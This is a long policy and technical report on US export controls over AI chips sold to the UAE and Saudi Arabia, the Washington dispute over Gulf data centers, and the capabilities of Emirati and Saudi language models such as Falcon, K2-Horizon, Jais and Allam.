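The rule probably costs Core42 and Humain little, since their biggest announced customers are American. But it closes off another way around the shortage of researchers. Chinese laboratories have skilled staff and too few chips, so a joint project on a Gulf cluster would have suited both sides. Such a project would now need American permission, because the control covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company. It applies only to companies, so it does not stop an Emirati laboratory from hiring individual Chinese researchers. Running an open-weight Chinese model for local users also seems unaffected, because the Chinese developer receives no computing power.

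In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Officials had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule 18 months earlier. A developer that trains a closed model in Abu Dhabi no longer has to consider whether it needs a license under that control to move the weights.

### Saudi Arabia's position

None of the exemptions in the July rule apply in Saudi Arabia. It is still in country group D:4, and in November BIS restored the license requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries to its regulations. Humain and Saudi ministries need a license for each purchase. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Bahrain as subject to the same requirement.

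American companies apparently need licenses there too. When BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand in November, it exempted qualifying American companies in those five countries, but Morrison Foerster mentions no such exemption for the D:4 group. xAI could therefore fill a 500-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi without a license, but would need one for the perhaps 220,000 to 250,000 GB300s at the site of the same size it plans with Humain. An American tenant has a good reason to choose the UAE if the offers are otherwise similar.

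Humain's existing license covers the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which is very likely too few for its October expansion plan. The plan includes about 6,000 B300s and 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. It exceeds the license if each Vera Rubin GPU counts as more than about 1.4 GB300s, even if Humain has not used any of the license yet. In that case, the chips due in mid-2027 will depend on an approval that Washington has not announced.

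Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates told Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, that outside capital "and a possible American majority" are how both G42 and Humain keep their access to chips. Humain is far from having an American majority. The PIF owns 51 percent and Aramco 49, so even if Aramco sold all its shares to Americans, they would hold only 49 percent. Selling a small stake through a stock market listing would do even less, since American minority shareholders did not make G42 a US company.

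Saudi Arabia seems more likely to win promotion through a political decision. BIS promoted the UAE largely for its military help, and President Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025, so a similar case for the kingdom is plausible. BIS could then copy the Emirati arrangement by putting Humain on a list, perhaps with an expiry date.

Until that happens, the licenses also affect the cost of borrowing, because banks that lend against a data center want to know that the chips will arrive, and no borrower in Saudi Arabia can promise that yet. Hancock reports that the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal estimates Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it debt, if developers build about half of the announced capacity.

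## The dispute in Washington over placing large AI sites in the Gulf

Most people in Washington who argue about the Gulf chip sales want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether a data center in Abu Dhabi helps. The supporters' best-known argument, that the Gulf would otherwise buy Chinese chips, was weak in 2026. Their argument that buyers who depend on the United States will behave well is better, but dependence takes effect more slowly than they tend to suggest.

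### The case for the sales

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, argued that refusing chips to friendly countries would push them toward China. A country that builds its data centers and trains its engineers around Huawei's equipment may not switch back for many years.

Supporters also point to gains for American companies. OpenAI gets a cluster in buildings that an Emirati company put up, Gulf funds invest in American sites, and a gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi avoids the wait for an American grid connection.

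Supporters of the deals also argue that selling American chips gives the United States control, because a buyer who needs new ones every year has to keep accepting American conditions. These include monitoring and checks on customers, and would not apply to a buyer of Chinese chips.

The Commerce Department justified the July exemption mainly by citing the UAE's help against Iran. That help explains why Washington wanted to please Abu Dhabi, but it doesn't show that the chips would be safe there.

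### What China could supply instead

Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend chips. In September it reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the better Ascend 910C in 2026. A 910C performs about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, against 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for a GB300, so that output equals

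600,000 × 0.8 ÷ 2.5 = about 190,000 GB300s

Even if Huawei had exported all of these chips, they would have provided less than half the computing power of the 500,000 American chips a year in the reported US-UAE deal. Matching G42's share, 100,000 GB300s, would have taken more than half of them. Counting newer Ascend models and chips from other Chinese manufacturers would raise the total, but it is unclear how many chips Chinese companies actually exported in 2026.

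Chinese companies' behavior suggests they had few chips to spare. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Chinese laboratories also rent American chips abroad. To fill a large Gulf order, Beijing would have had to take chips from companies already short of them.

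The supporters' argument could become stronger if Chinese chip production grows. It is also stronger for inference than for training, because Abu Dhabi could run a national chatbot on a few thousand Huawei Ascend chips. But selling American chips does not keep Chinese AI out of the Gulf, since anyone with an Nvidia GB300 can run a Chinese open-weight model on it.

### Diversion and Chinese customers

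Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised the risk that controlled technology would be diverted in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She called the UAE a leading hub for passing the technology on to China and the Middle East, and cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled its own staff, who warned of diversion. House Democrats complained in a letter from Kamlager-Dove's office (2026) that Commerce had offered no evidence that the risk had fallen.

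Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their controls on weapons-related goods.

Supporters of the sites argue that chips would be hard to steal from a large AI site. Each liquid-cooled rack holds 72 GB300s and weighs more than a tonne, and an inspector can count the racks. Huang said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after computer makers had built the chips into systems and sold them. Lawmakers' concerns about smuggling have centered on intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

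Small Emirati resellers are a more likely source of leaked AI chips than Stargate UAE, and they still need licenses, so the July rule probably adds little risk of chip smuggling. It may add more risk for the military and dual-use goods that other Emirati recipients can now get without individual licenses. G42's own exemption covers only computing hardware, although Warren's letter says the company has license-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology".

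Chip rentals are harder to police because the chips are never shipped to the customer. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that "knowing your end users is a real problem for the world, for us". *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) discusses the November rule on Chinese customers.

The rule's threshold of about 200 GB300s is strict as written, but enforcing it requires a provider to find out who is behind a customer, and a shell company in Dubai can hide its owners. Large-scale training is easier to spot than running a chatbot, since few unknown companies need thousands of GPUs for weeks. G42's promised monitoring system would help. The July rule also removed a useful check. Each time a license came up, officials used to argue over whether companies like G42 would serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce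 official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate.

### G42's record in China

The Senate Banking Democrats' staff report *American National Security FOR SALE* collects much of the case against G42. The report is partisan but relies on press investigations. G42 built its infrastructure with Chinese partners, including Huawei, and had close business ties to the genetics company BGI. The US government has blacklisted both companies and considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which would have required suppliers to get a license before selling G42 American technology.

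More serious claims come from unpublished government intelligence. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American spies under President Biden believed China had upgraded its missiles using technology from the UAE. The Democrats attribute this to G42 and say the technology was American, but the headline of the article they cite calls it Emirati. That matters because US export law might not have covered Emirati technology. Warren's letter also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications showed China hoping to use its ties with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms.

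Those intercepts are evidence only of what China wanted. Neither Warren nor the staff report cites a case in which AI chips licensed for the UAE ended up in China.

G42's break with China was only partly a sacrifice. G42 paid to replace its Huawei equipment, and inspectors can verify the replacement. But its Chinese investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to a Bloomberg article that the Democrats cite. The Democrats see the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to China. It could also have been an ordinary way to leave a business without selling at a loss, but Abu Dhabi kept its stake in those companies.

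### Weights, lost capacity and repression

A thief would gain more from a frontier model's weights than from a few racks of chips. At one byte per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. The operator can encrypt stored weights and restrict outgoing traffic, since answers to users are mostly text and need little bandwidth.

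Spies also target sites in the United States, as supporters can fairly point out, but the host government in Abu Dhabi could steal model weights much more easily than an outsider could, because it controls the police, the work visas and probably the guards at the gate. A laboratory could keep its newest weights at home and run only released models in the Gulf. This would be easy for the laboratory, but the Gulf site would then do no frontier training.

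Another objection is that each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for an American data center, at least while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. This objection is much weaker if an American company uses the chip, and a GPU running in Abu Dhabi is more useful than one sitting idle in Texas until it can get power. Under the split reported in 2025, American users would clearly lose only the 100,000 chips a year going to G42. American companies would control the rest, though the chips would be within range of Iranian drones.

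Critics also worry about repression. The Democrats' report says that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, used to run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. Language models would let a government read far more of what such an app collects. But this takes remarkably little computing. Suppose each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents sends 50 messages a day, each 30 tokens long. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to read one token, so the total is

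11 million × 50 × 30 × 6 × 10¹⁰ = about 10²¹ FLOP a day

Thirteen GB300s running at 35 percent of their nominal speed could do that. Real systems would need more, perhaps several dozen, but still far fewer than a campus would hold. Repression is a good reason to be careful about which services American companies sell to Emirati security agencies, but a poor one for limiting the country to 35,000 GPUs instead of 100,000.

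### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two lieutenants of Sheikh Tahnoun signed a deal to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company owned partly by the Trump family, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and the company confirmed it to Fortune (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). Half the money was due immediately, including up to $187 million for the Trump family. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

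In May 2025, shortly before the two governments announced the chip framework, MGX said it would use World Liberty's new digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a token backs it with dollars or similar assets and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and the Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that about $30 million of that would go to the Trump family. The sheikh has since also taken a 49 percent stake in a Trump-linked bank venture, according to a Journal report summarized in The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

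Warren called the World Liberty deal "corruption, plain and simple". A company spokesman told ABC News that any link to the chip decisions was "100% false", and that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy and a co-founder of the company, had any part in the sale. The White House said there was no conflict because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, note that a blind trust normally has an independent trustee. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026), Trump confirmed in November 2026 that he co-owns World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors.

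The order of events is consistent with a purchase of favors but does not prove one. Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for as many chips as the UAE's G42 on the same day, although the reported stake was Emirati. But only the UAE got the July exemption, reportedly against staff advice. Its help against Iran is a plausible reason for the exemption, and a CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule that the investment had influenced it.

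Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision anyway, but "we've got no way to know that". The investment may have made American permission easier for Abu Dhabi to get, but it has also given a later president an easy reason to withdraw that permission.

### Who depends on whom

Washington controls the supply of new chips and can rewrite its list of approved buyers in days. Abu Dhabi also has considerable bargaining power. It hosts American troops, helped in the war, has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, and will house part of OpenAI's computing capacity.

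Each new building at Stargate UAE would make US companies more dependent on the site and so give the UAE more leverage in Washington. OpenAI could manage without the first 200 megawatts, but by Epoch AI's estimates the finished gigawatt would have about twice the computing capacity that OpenAI's Abilene site has now. If a president then wanted to cut off the UAE, OpenAI and Oracle would have good reason to lobby against it.

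Abu Dhabi could threaten to turn off OpenAI's power, but if it did so, it would lose the rent and probably all future tenants. Washington could stop chip deliveries to G42 with little harm to itself, because Nvidia could easily find other buyers.

### If Washington stopped the supply

The installed chips would keep working. Suppose the first phase holds 100,000 GB300s, each GPU fails on average once in five years, and nobody can repair them. Suppose also that the size of the world's largest AI site keeps doubling every seven months, starting from Colossus 2 today.

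| Time since the cutoff | GPUs still working | Compute compared with the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 17 percent |
| One year | 82,000 | 4 percent |
| Two years | 67,000 | 1 percent |

The lack of new chips matters much more than GPU failures. Even if every GPU survived for two years, the site would then have less than 2 percent of the largest site's compute. Engineers could take parts from some racks to repair others, so the failure rate in the table is pessimistic.

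Losing Nvidia's software support would be a nuisance at first. Installed programs would keep running, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. Much of the other software that developers use for training is open source. Over time, the operator would go without security fixes and speed improvements.

A laboratory cut off from new chips could finish any training run it had started and probably train another model or two before its hardware became a serious handicap. A good team might go two years before that happened by finding more efficient methods.

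### If the host seized the site

If Emirati soldiers took over the first phase once it was full and running, Abu Dhabi would gain up to 100,000 GB300s, enough to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. It might also get a copy of any model weights on the machines, if the American operators had not encrypted or erased them first.

If Abu Dhabi seized the cluster, it would not get the people who run it, and it might spend weeks regaining access to locked systems. OpenAI's training code, its records of failed experiments and most of its data could be elsewhere. Abu Dhabi could use a frontier model's weights immediately, but it would not learn from them how to make the next model.

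The UAE would risk enormous losses if it seized the site. The first phase costs about $7.6 billion, while the UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, much of which Washington could freeze. Abu Dhabi would also risk losing American protection against Iran. Seizing the site would make sense only if relations had already collapsed, or if a model on the machines was worth more than the alliance.

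Abu Dhabi would find it more tempting to copy the weights secretly than to seize a site by force, because it would keep its chips, tenants and investments unless someone noticed. American security conditions should probably focus more on espionage than on armed seizure.

Washington's power to veto a Gulf training run depends on who controls the machines. It can order an American company such as OpenAI or Oracle to stop a run, which is close to a complete veto. It has no such power over an Emirati agency that owns its chips, and a two-week run could be over before American officials had agreed on a response. But a Gulf laboratory would need new chips within a few years to keep training better models. By withholding them, Washington could very likely stop the laboratory from staying at the frontier, even though it can't reliably stop it from training one frontier model.

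### The bills in Congress

Leaders in the House and Senate have agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). All three are aimed mainly at China but would also affect the Gulf.

| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips like the GB300 to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; targets remote use by Chinese AI companies; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced-chip sales | Fewer Chinese tenants; possible delays for Humain if the 30-day review covers Saudi licenses |
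| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | New chips would need tracking or inspection |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | Fewer Chinese chips for the Gulf to buy instead |

As Faisal describes them, none of the bills would cancel the UAE's July exemption. The provision letting Congress block licenses would not affect OpenAI or G42 in the UAE as long as they needed no license, so it is a bigger risk for Humain.

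The Chip Security Act could help the Gulf by easing fears of chip smuggling. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, Commerce would have up to a year to require a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which could give an owner time to hide the fact that chips are missing. Without waiting for the bill, Nvidia announced in late November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips. Huang warned senators that some countries may refuse the software. If a Gulf government refused it, critics in Congress would have a strong argument against placing large AI sites there.

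The bills have a good chance of becoming law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants its military spending. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI security, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. The odds have probably risen since then, because Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3. The measures still face some opposition. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for keeping such controls out of the defense bill to protect the chip industry, and in 2025 Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure.

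### Nvidia, the Commerce Department and the next president

Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over the affair on November 12 and returned on November 23 after Trump vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). While Huang was out, Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but check end users more carefully and announce fewer new deals. That still looks likely with Huang back, because the Justice and Commerce departments are investigating whether Nvidia's customers passed chips on to China.

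The pressure on Lutnick may matter more for G42. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. He would also decide on a new application from G42, which needs an answer before its approval expires in April. It would be awkward for him to renew the approval of a company whose chairman invested in the president's family business during a chip-smuggling inquiry. A majority sale to American owners would make the renewal easier to defend.

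The next president takes office in January 2029, a few months after the first gigawatt is likely to be finished and before most of the other four gigawatts can be. That president could reverse the July rule without Congress. The American companies will probably keep their access, because cutting them off would leave them with aging machines in expensive buildings. G42's access is much easier to attack, so a bank lending against chips that G42 has not yet received has reason not to count on that access beyond 2028.

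## Language models built in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Laboratories in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have released language models since 2023, but none was at the frontier at the end of 2026. The strongest is probably MBZUAI's K2-Horizon, released in November 2026. It scores about as well on hard science questions as the best American models did a year earlier. The region's developers have done much better in two narrower areas, Arabic and small models.

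The compute figures below use the rule of 6 × weights × tokens and cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Model | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Hardware | Starting point | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais (G42's Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras; 2023) | 13 billion | 0.4 trillion | Cerebras | From scratch | 3 × 10²² |
| Falcon 180B (TII, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s | From scratch | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
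| Allam 7B (Saudi data authority, 2025) | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | Nvidia GPUs | From scratch | 2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-H1 34B (TII, 2025) | 34 billion | 18 trillion | Nvidia H100s | From scratch | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Think (MBZUAI and G42, September 2025) | 32 billion | None of its own | Cerebras, for inference | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Mostly Alibaba's |
| K2-V2 (MBZUAI, December 2025) | 70 billion | About 12 trillion | Nvidia H200s | From scratch | 5 × 10²⁴ |
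| K2-Horizon, largest model (MBZUAI, November 2026) | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 15.1 trillion | Nvidia H200s | From scratch | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

### Falcon 180B and the turn to small models

TII came closest to the frontier in September 2023, with Falcon 180B. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) ranks it among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. But Falcon 180B was well behind GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, where it got about 70 percent of the questions right and GPT-4 got 86 percent.

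The difference in compute was also large. For Falcon 180B, the rule gives

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹ weights) × (3.5 × 10¹² tokens) = about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, 5.5 times as much as Falcon 180B's. At 40 percent of their nominal speed, TII's 4,096 rented A100s would have needed about 12 weeks to train Falcon 180B and nearly 16 months to train a model with GPT-4's compute. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed to G42 two years later could train Falcon 180B in about a day and a half.

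TII then stopped making very large models, probably in part because Falcon 180B was expensive to use. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 360 gigabytes, so it needs at least five 80-gigabyte A100s to hold it. It was also soon clearly surpassed by Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, which was less than half the size but was trained on more than four times as much text. To keep competing on size, TII would have needed many times more chips, just after the US had begun requiring licenses to export them to the UAE.

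TII's later models are small, but it did not cut training compute much. Falcon-H1 34B, from May 2025, took almost exactly as much compute as Falcon 180B. It is a fifth the size, was trained on five times as much text, and fits on a single large GPU. TII reported that it matched or beat open models with 70 billion weights. That was a good result for its size, but OpenAI and Google already had much stronger models that reasoned at length before answering.

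### How Falcon-H1 mixes attention with a state-space model

Most language models rely on attention, which lets the model look back at every earlier token when it writes the next one. To do this, it has to keep a record of each token in memory. K2-Horizon's largest model, which uses attention throughout, has 61 layers. Each layer stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

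61 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = about 250 kilobytes per token

The model can handle texts of up to about 524,000 tokens. At that length the record takes up 131 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H200.

A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with every token:

new state = *a* × old state + contribution of the new token

The memory needed is the same after a million tokens as after ten, but old information fades. If *a* is 0.99, a token's contribution shrinks to about 0.004 percent of its original size after 1,000 more tokens. Modern versions adjust *a* for each token, which lets the model keep important information for longer, but they still tend to do worse at recalling details from far back. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) gives this as the reason for hybrid models, which add some attention to make up for the fading.

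Falcon-H1 is a hybrid model in which each layer runs attention and a state-space model side by side on the same input and combines their outputs. The attention part can be small because it only has to handle exact recall. TII reported that on very long texts the 34-billion-parameter version generated text up to eight times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size. This speed matters most to people who run models on few chips, but it does not by itself make a model more capable.

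In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter version trained to reason through problems, and a family of Arabic models with the same hybrid design. The 2025 AIME is a difficult American mathematics contest for high school students. TII reported that Falcon-H1R scored 83 percent on it, which no model of any size could have done two years earlier.

### The K2 Think dispute

MBZUAI released its first K2 model, with 65 billion weights, in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI releases K2 V2 open-source reasoning model*. The K2 name became widely known in September 2025, when the university and G42 launched K2 Think. MBZUAI (2025) said this system, with 32 billion weights, outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times its size.

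K2 Think was built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its makers openly said in *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They trained that model further on an existing collection of worked solutions, then by trial and error on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. When a user asks a question, a second model first writes a plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and another outside model compares them and picks the best.

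Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich published a critique, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). They had three main objections:

- About half of the problems in one test, Omni-MATH-Hard, were also in K2 Think's training data.
- K2 Think got three attempts and an outside judge, while its rivals got one attempt each.
- The comparison used older versions of some rivals, or settings that made them reason less.

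The first objection is the most damaging because the makers calculated their headline score by pooling four mathematics tests and counting every question equally. Omni-MATH-Hard supplied 173 of the 263 questions, or 66 percent, so if half of those had leaked into the training data, a third of the score was unreliable. In the Zurich group's own tests, K2 Think did worse than OpenAI's considerably smaller open-weight model, GPT-OSS 20B.

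The second objection depends partly on what one wants to compare. Cheng and colleagues presented K2 Think as a complete system, and a user does get the best of three answers. But they also credited the result to a model of "merely 32 billion parameters", which leaves out the models that wrote the plan and chose the answer. By their own figures, the model was decent without this help, solving about 72 percent of the AIME 2025 problems on a single attempt after only the first round of training.

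MBZUAI's most substantial answer to the Zurich critique was the next version of K2 Think, in January 2026. *K2 Think V2* (2026) does not mention the critique, but the changes address much of it. The team replaced Qwen with its own K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights, removed questions that overlapped with the main tests from its training data, and had the evaluation company Artificial Analysis test the result. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate on questions of fact had fallen from 89 percent for K2-V2 to 52 percent for K2 Think V2.

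MBZUAI calls the new version "fully sovereign". That description is fair for the model itself, which no longer contains anyone else's weights, but less accurate for the data, because some of the science questions came from a collection published by Nvidia.

The new version was strong in mathematics and weak elsewhere. It scored 90 percent on AIME 2025 but only 9.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, according to the model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *K2 Think V2*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two months earlier, scored 95 percent on the first and about 37 percent on the second, so comparing the two models on contest mathematics alone would understate the gap between them.

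### K2-Horizon

MBZUAI's model laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models, opened in May 2025 and works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its most ambitious release so far is a family of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team made them.

The largest is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers the weights are divided into 192 blocks, called experts, and the model chooses eight of them for each token, along with one that it always uses. Only about 23.6 billion weights are therefore active at a time, and the compute rule uses that number:

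6 × (2.36 × 10¹⁰) × (1.51 × 10¹³) = about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less compute than Falcon 180B took three years earlier. The 32-billion-weight model in the same family took twice this amount, because all its weights are active and it was trained on 22 trillion tokens. Pretraining all six models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

No large Emirati or Saudi training run in the table comes close to GPT-4's compute, let alone the 10²⁶ FLOP that the first big chip approvals made possible. The 35,000 GB300s in G42's license could have pretrained K2-Horizon's largest model in less than a day. These models are better evidence of what MBZUAI can do with a modest cluster that it shares with other users than of what it could do with a very large one.

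The team did gain experience that is hard to buy. During the training of a large model, the error in its predictions can suddenly jump and not come back down, and engineers then have to return to an earlier saved copy and try again. The team did this 40 times while pretraining the largest model. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, a little under 1 percent of the run. At one point the run restarted more than forty times from the same saved copy before returning to an earlier one fixed the problem.

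The weights are MBZUAI's own, but the model learned a good deal from Chinese models. After pretraining, the team trained five specialist versions for tasks such as web search and office work, and merged them into one model. The team then trained the merged model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, which it created mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, open-weight models from Chinese companies.

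| Test | After merging | After the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 46.1 | 70.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with software tools) | 19.5 | 34.0 |

These are very large gains for the last step. Using a stronger model as a teacher is common and sensible, and the team also developed methods that go beyond copying the teacher. But relying on a teacher works better for following the leaders than for overtaking them. It also means that MBZUAI still relied on Chinese laboratories after it dropped Qwen in January.

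K2-Horizon may come closest to leading in openness. Most developers of open-weight models publish little beyond the finished weights, but MBZUAI also published 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code and the training logs. Very few developers release this much, and researchers can use it to study how a model learns. The Emirates gain goodwill and perhaps recruits, but no exclusive advantage, since anyone can download the result. G42 has also endorsed open models. When it joined an alliance started by Nvidia in July 2026, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

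### Arabic and small models

More than 400 million people use Arabic every day, but building language models for it is difficult. People write formally in Modern Standard Arabic and speak in regional dialects, which they often type in Latin letters. Good Arabic text is scarce online, and much of it is religious, classical or news writing.

The Jais models are the UAE's main attempt at this problem. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, which G42's subsidiary Inception built with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. The developers have since alternated between training from scratch and adapting other models. They made one early series by adding Arabic to Meta's Llama 2. For the 70-billion-weight model in *Jais 2* (2026), they again trained from scratch, on much less text than was used for comparable models. For the third generation, in November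 2026, they adapted all six K2-Horizon models.

*Jais 3* (2026) shows how scarce natural Arabic is. Web text and literature supplied only about 19 percent of the additional pretraining data. Translated and artificially generated Arabic made up about 38 percent, including a large amount written in Latin letters. The team also mixed in some of K2-Horizon's original training data, because a model trained only on a new language tends to lose older skills.

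The method produced models that score between 9 and 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the K2-Horizon models they started from. They lead or match the best open models at every size, and the largest is about level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic. These are the developers' own results, and the developers also removed 5.3 percent of the test questions after three AI judges had all flagged them as faulty. The removals look justified, since the errors included an answer key that still gave NATO 15 members instead of 32.

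Matching Claude Sonnet 5 is impressive, but it is also a warning, because Anthropic built that model for general use and it still equals the best that a team specializing in Arabic could produce. If general models keep improving in Arabic, the Gulf developers' advantage may shrink to dialects, local culture, price and the freedom to run the model on one's own machines. Those are good reasons for a government to want such a model, but they have little to do with reaching the frontier.

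Saudi Arabia's Allam has a similar purpose. The kingdom's data and AI authority created it, and Humain later took it over. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes adding Arabic tokens to an existing model's vocabulary and then training the model on a mixture of Arabic and English. A vocabulary designed for English splits Arabic words into many small pieces, which makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process. The authority built the first versions on Llama 2 and later trained one with 7 billion weights from scratch.

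Allam's developers had unusual access to data. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organizations helped assemble over 3 trillion tokens of Arabic and English. The 2024 models set records on several Arabic tests. In August 2025 Humain launched a chat app running a version of Allam with 34 billion weights. Even if Humain had trained that version from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, it would have used only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Falcon 180B. Saudi Arabia has so far shown less ability to develop models than the UAE, and nothing in Allam's record suggests an attempt to build a frontier model.

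The best results with small models also come from the Emirates. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-weight model beats similarly sized open models on most tests, and both it and the 3.7-billion-weight version lead by wide margins at fixing real software bugs. Another model in the family does nearly as well as the 32-billion-weight version while activating only one-seventh as many weights. Leading a size class depends more on good data and careful experiments than on a huge cluster, so these results are decent evidence of skill. But the largest developers put most of their effort into their biggest models, so it is easier to lead among small ones.

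### The distance to the frontier at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis, which tested K2 Think V2, combines nine tests into an index of general ability. *K2-Horizon* gives results for all nine under the company's test settings. The table compares MBZUAI's largest model with GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5 on the seven tests that have simple percentage scores.

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
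|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 16.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning about long documents) | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Average | 50.1 | 55.9 | 56.8 |

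K2-Horizon does best on tasks that require using tools or reading long documents, and worst on those that require deep scientific knowledge. Its average score is about six points below GLM-5.2's and nearly seven below Claude Sonnet 5's. This average only roughly approximates the official index, which includes two more tests.

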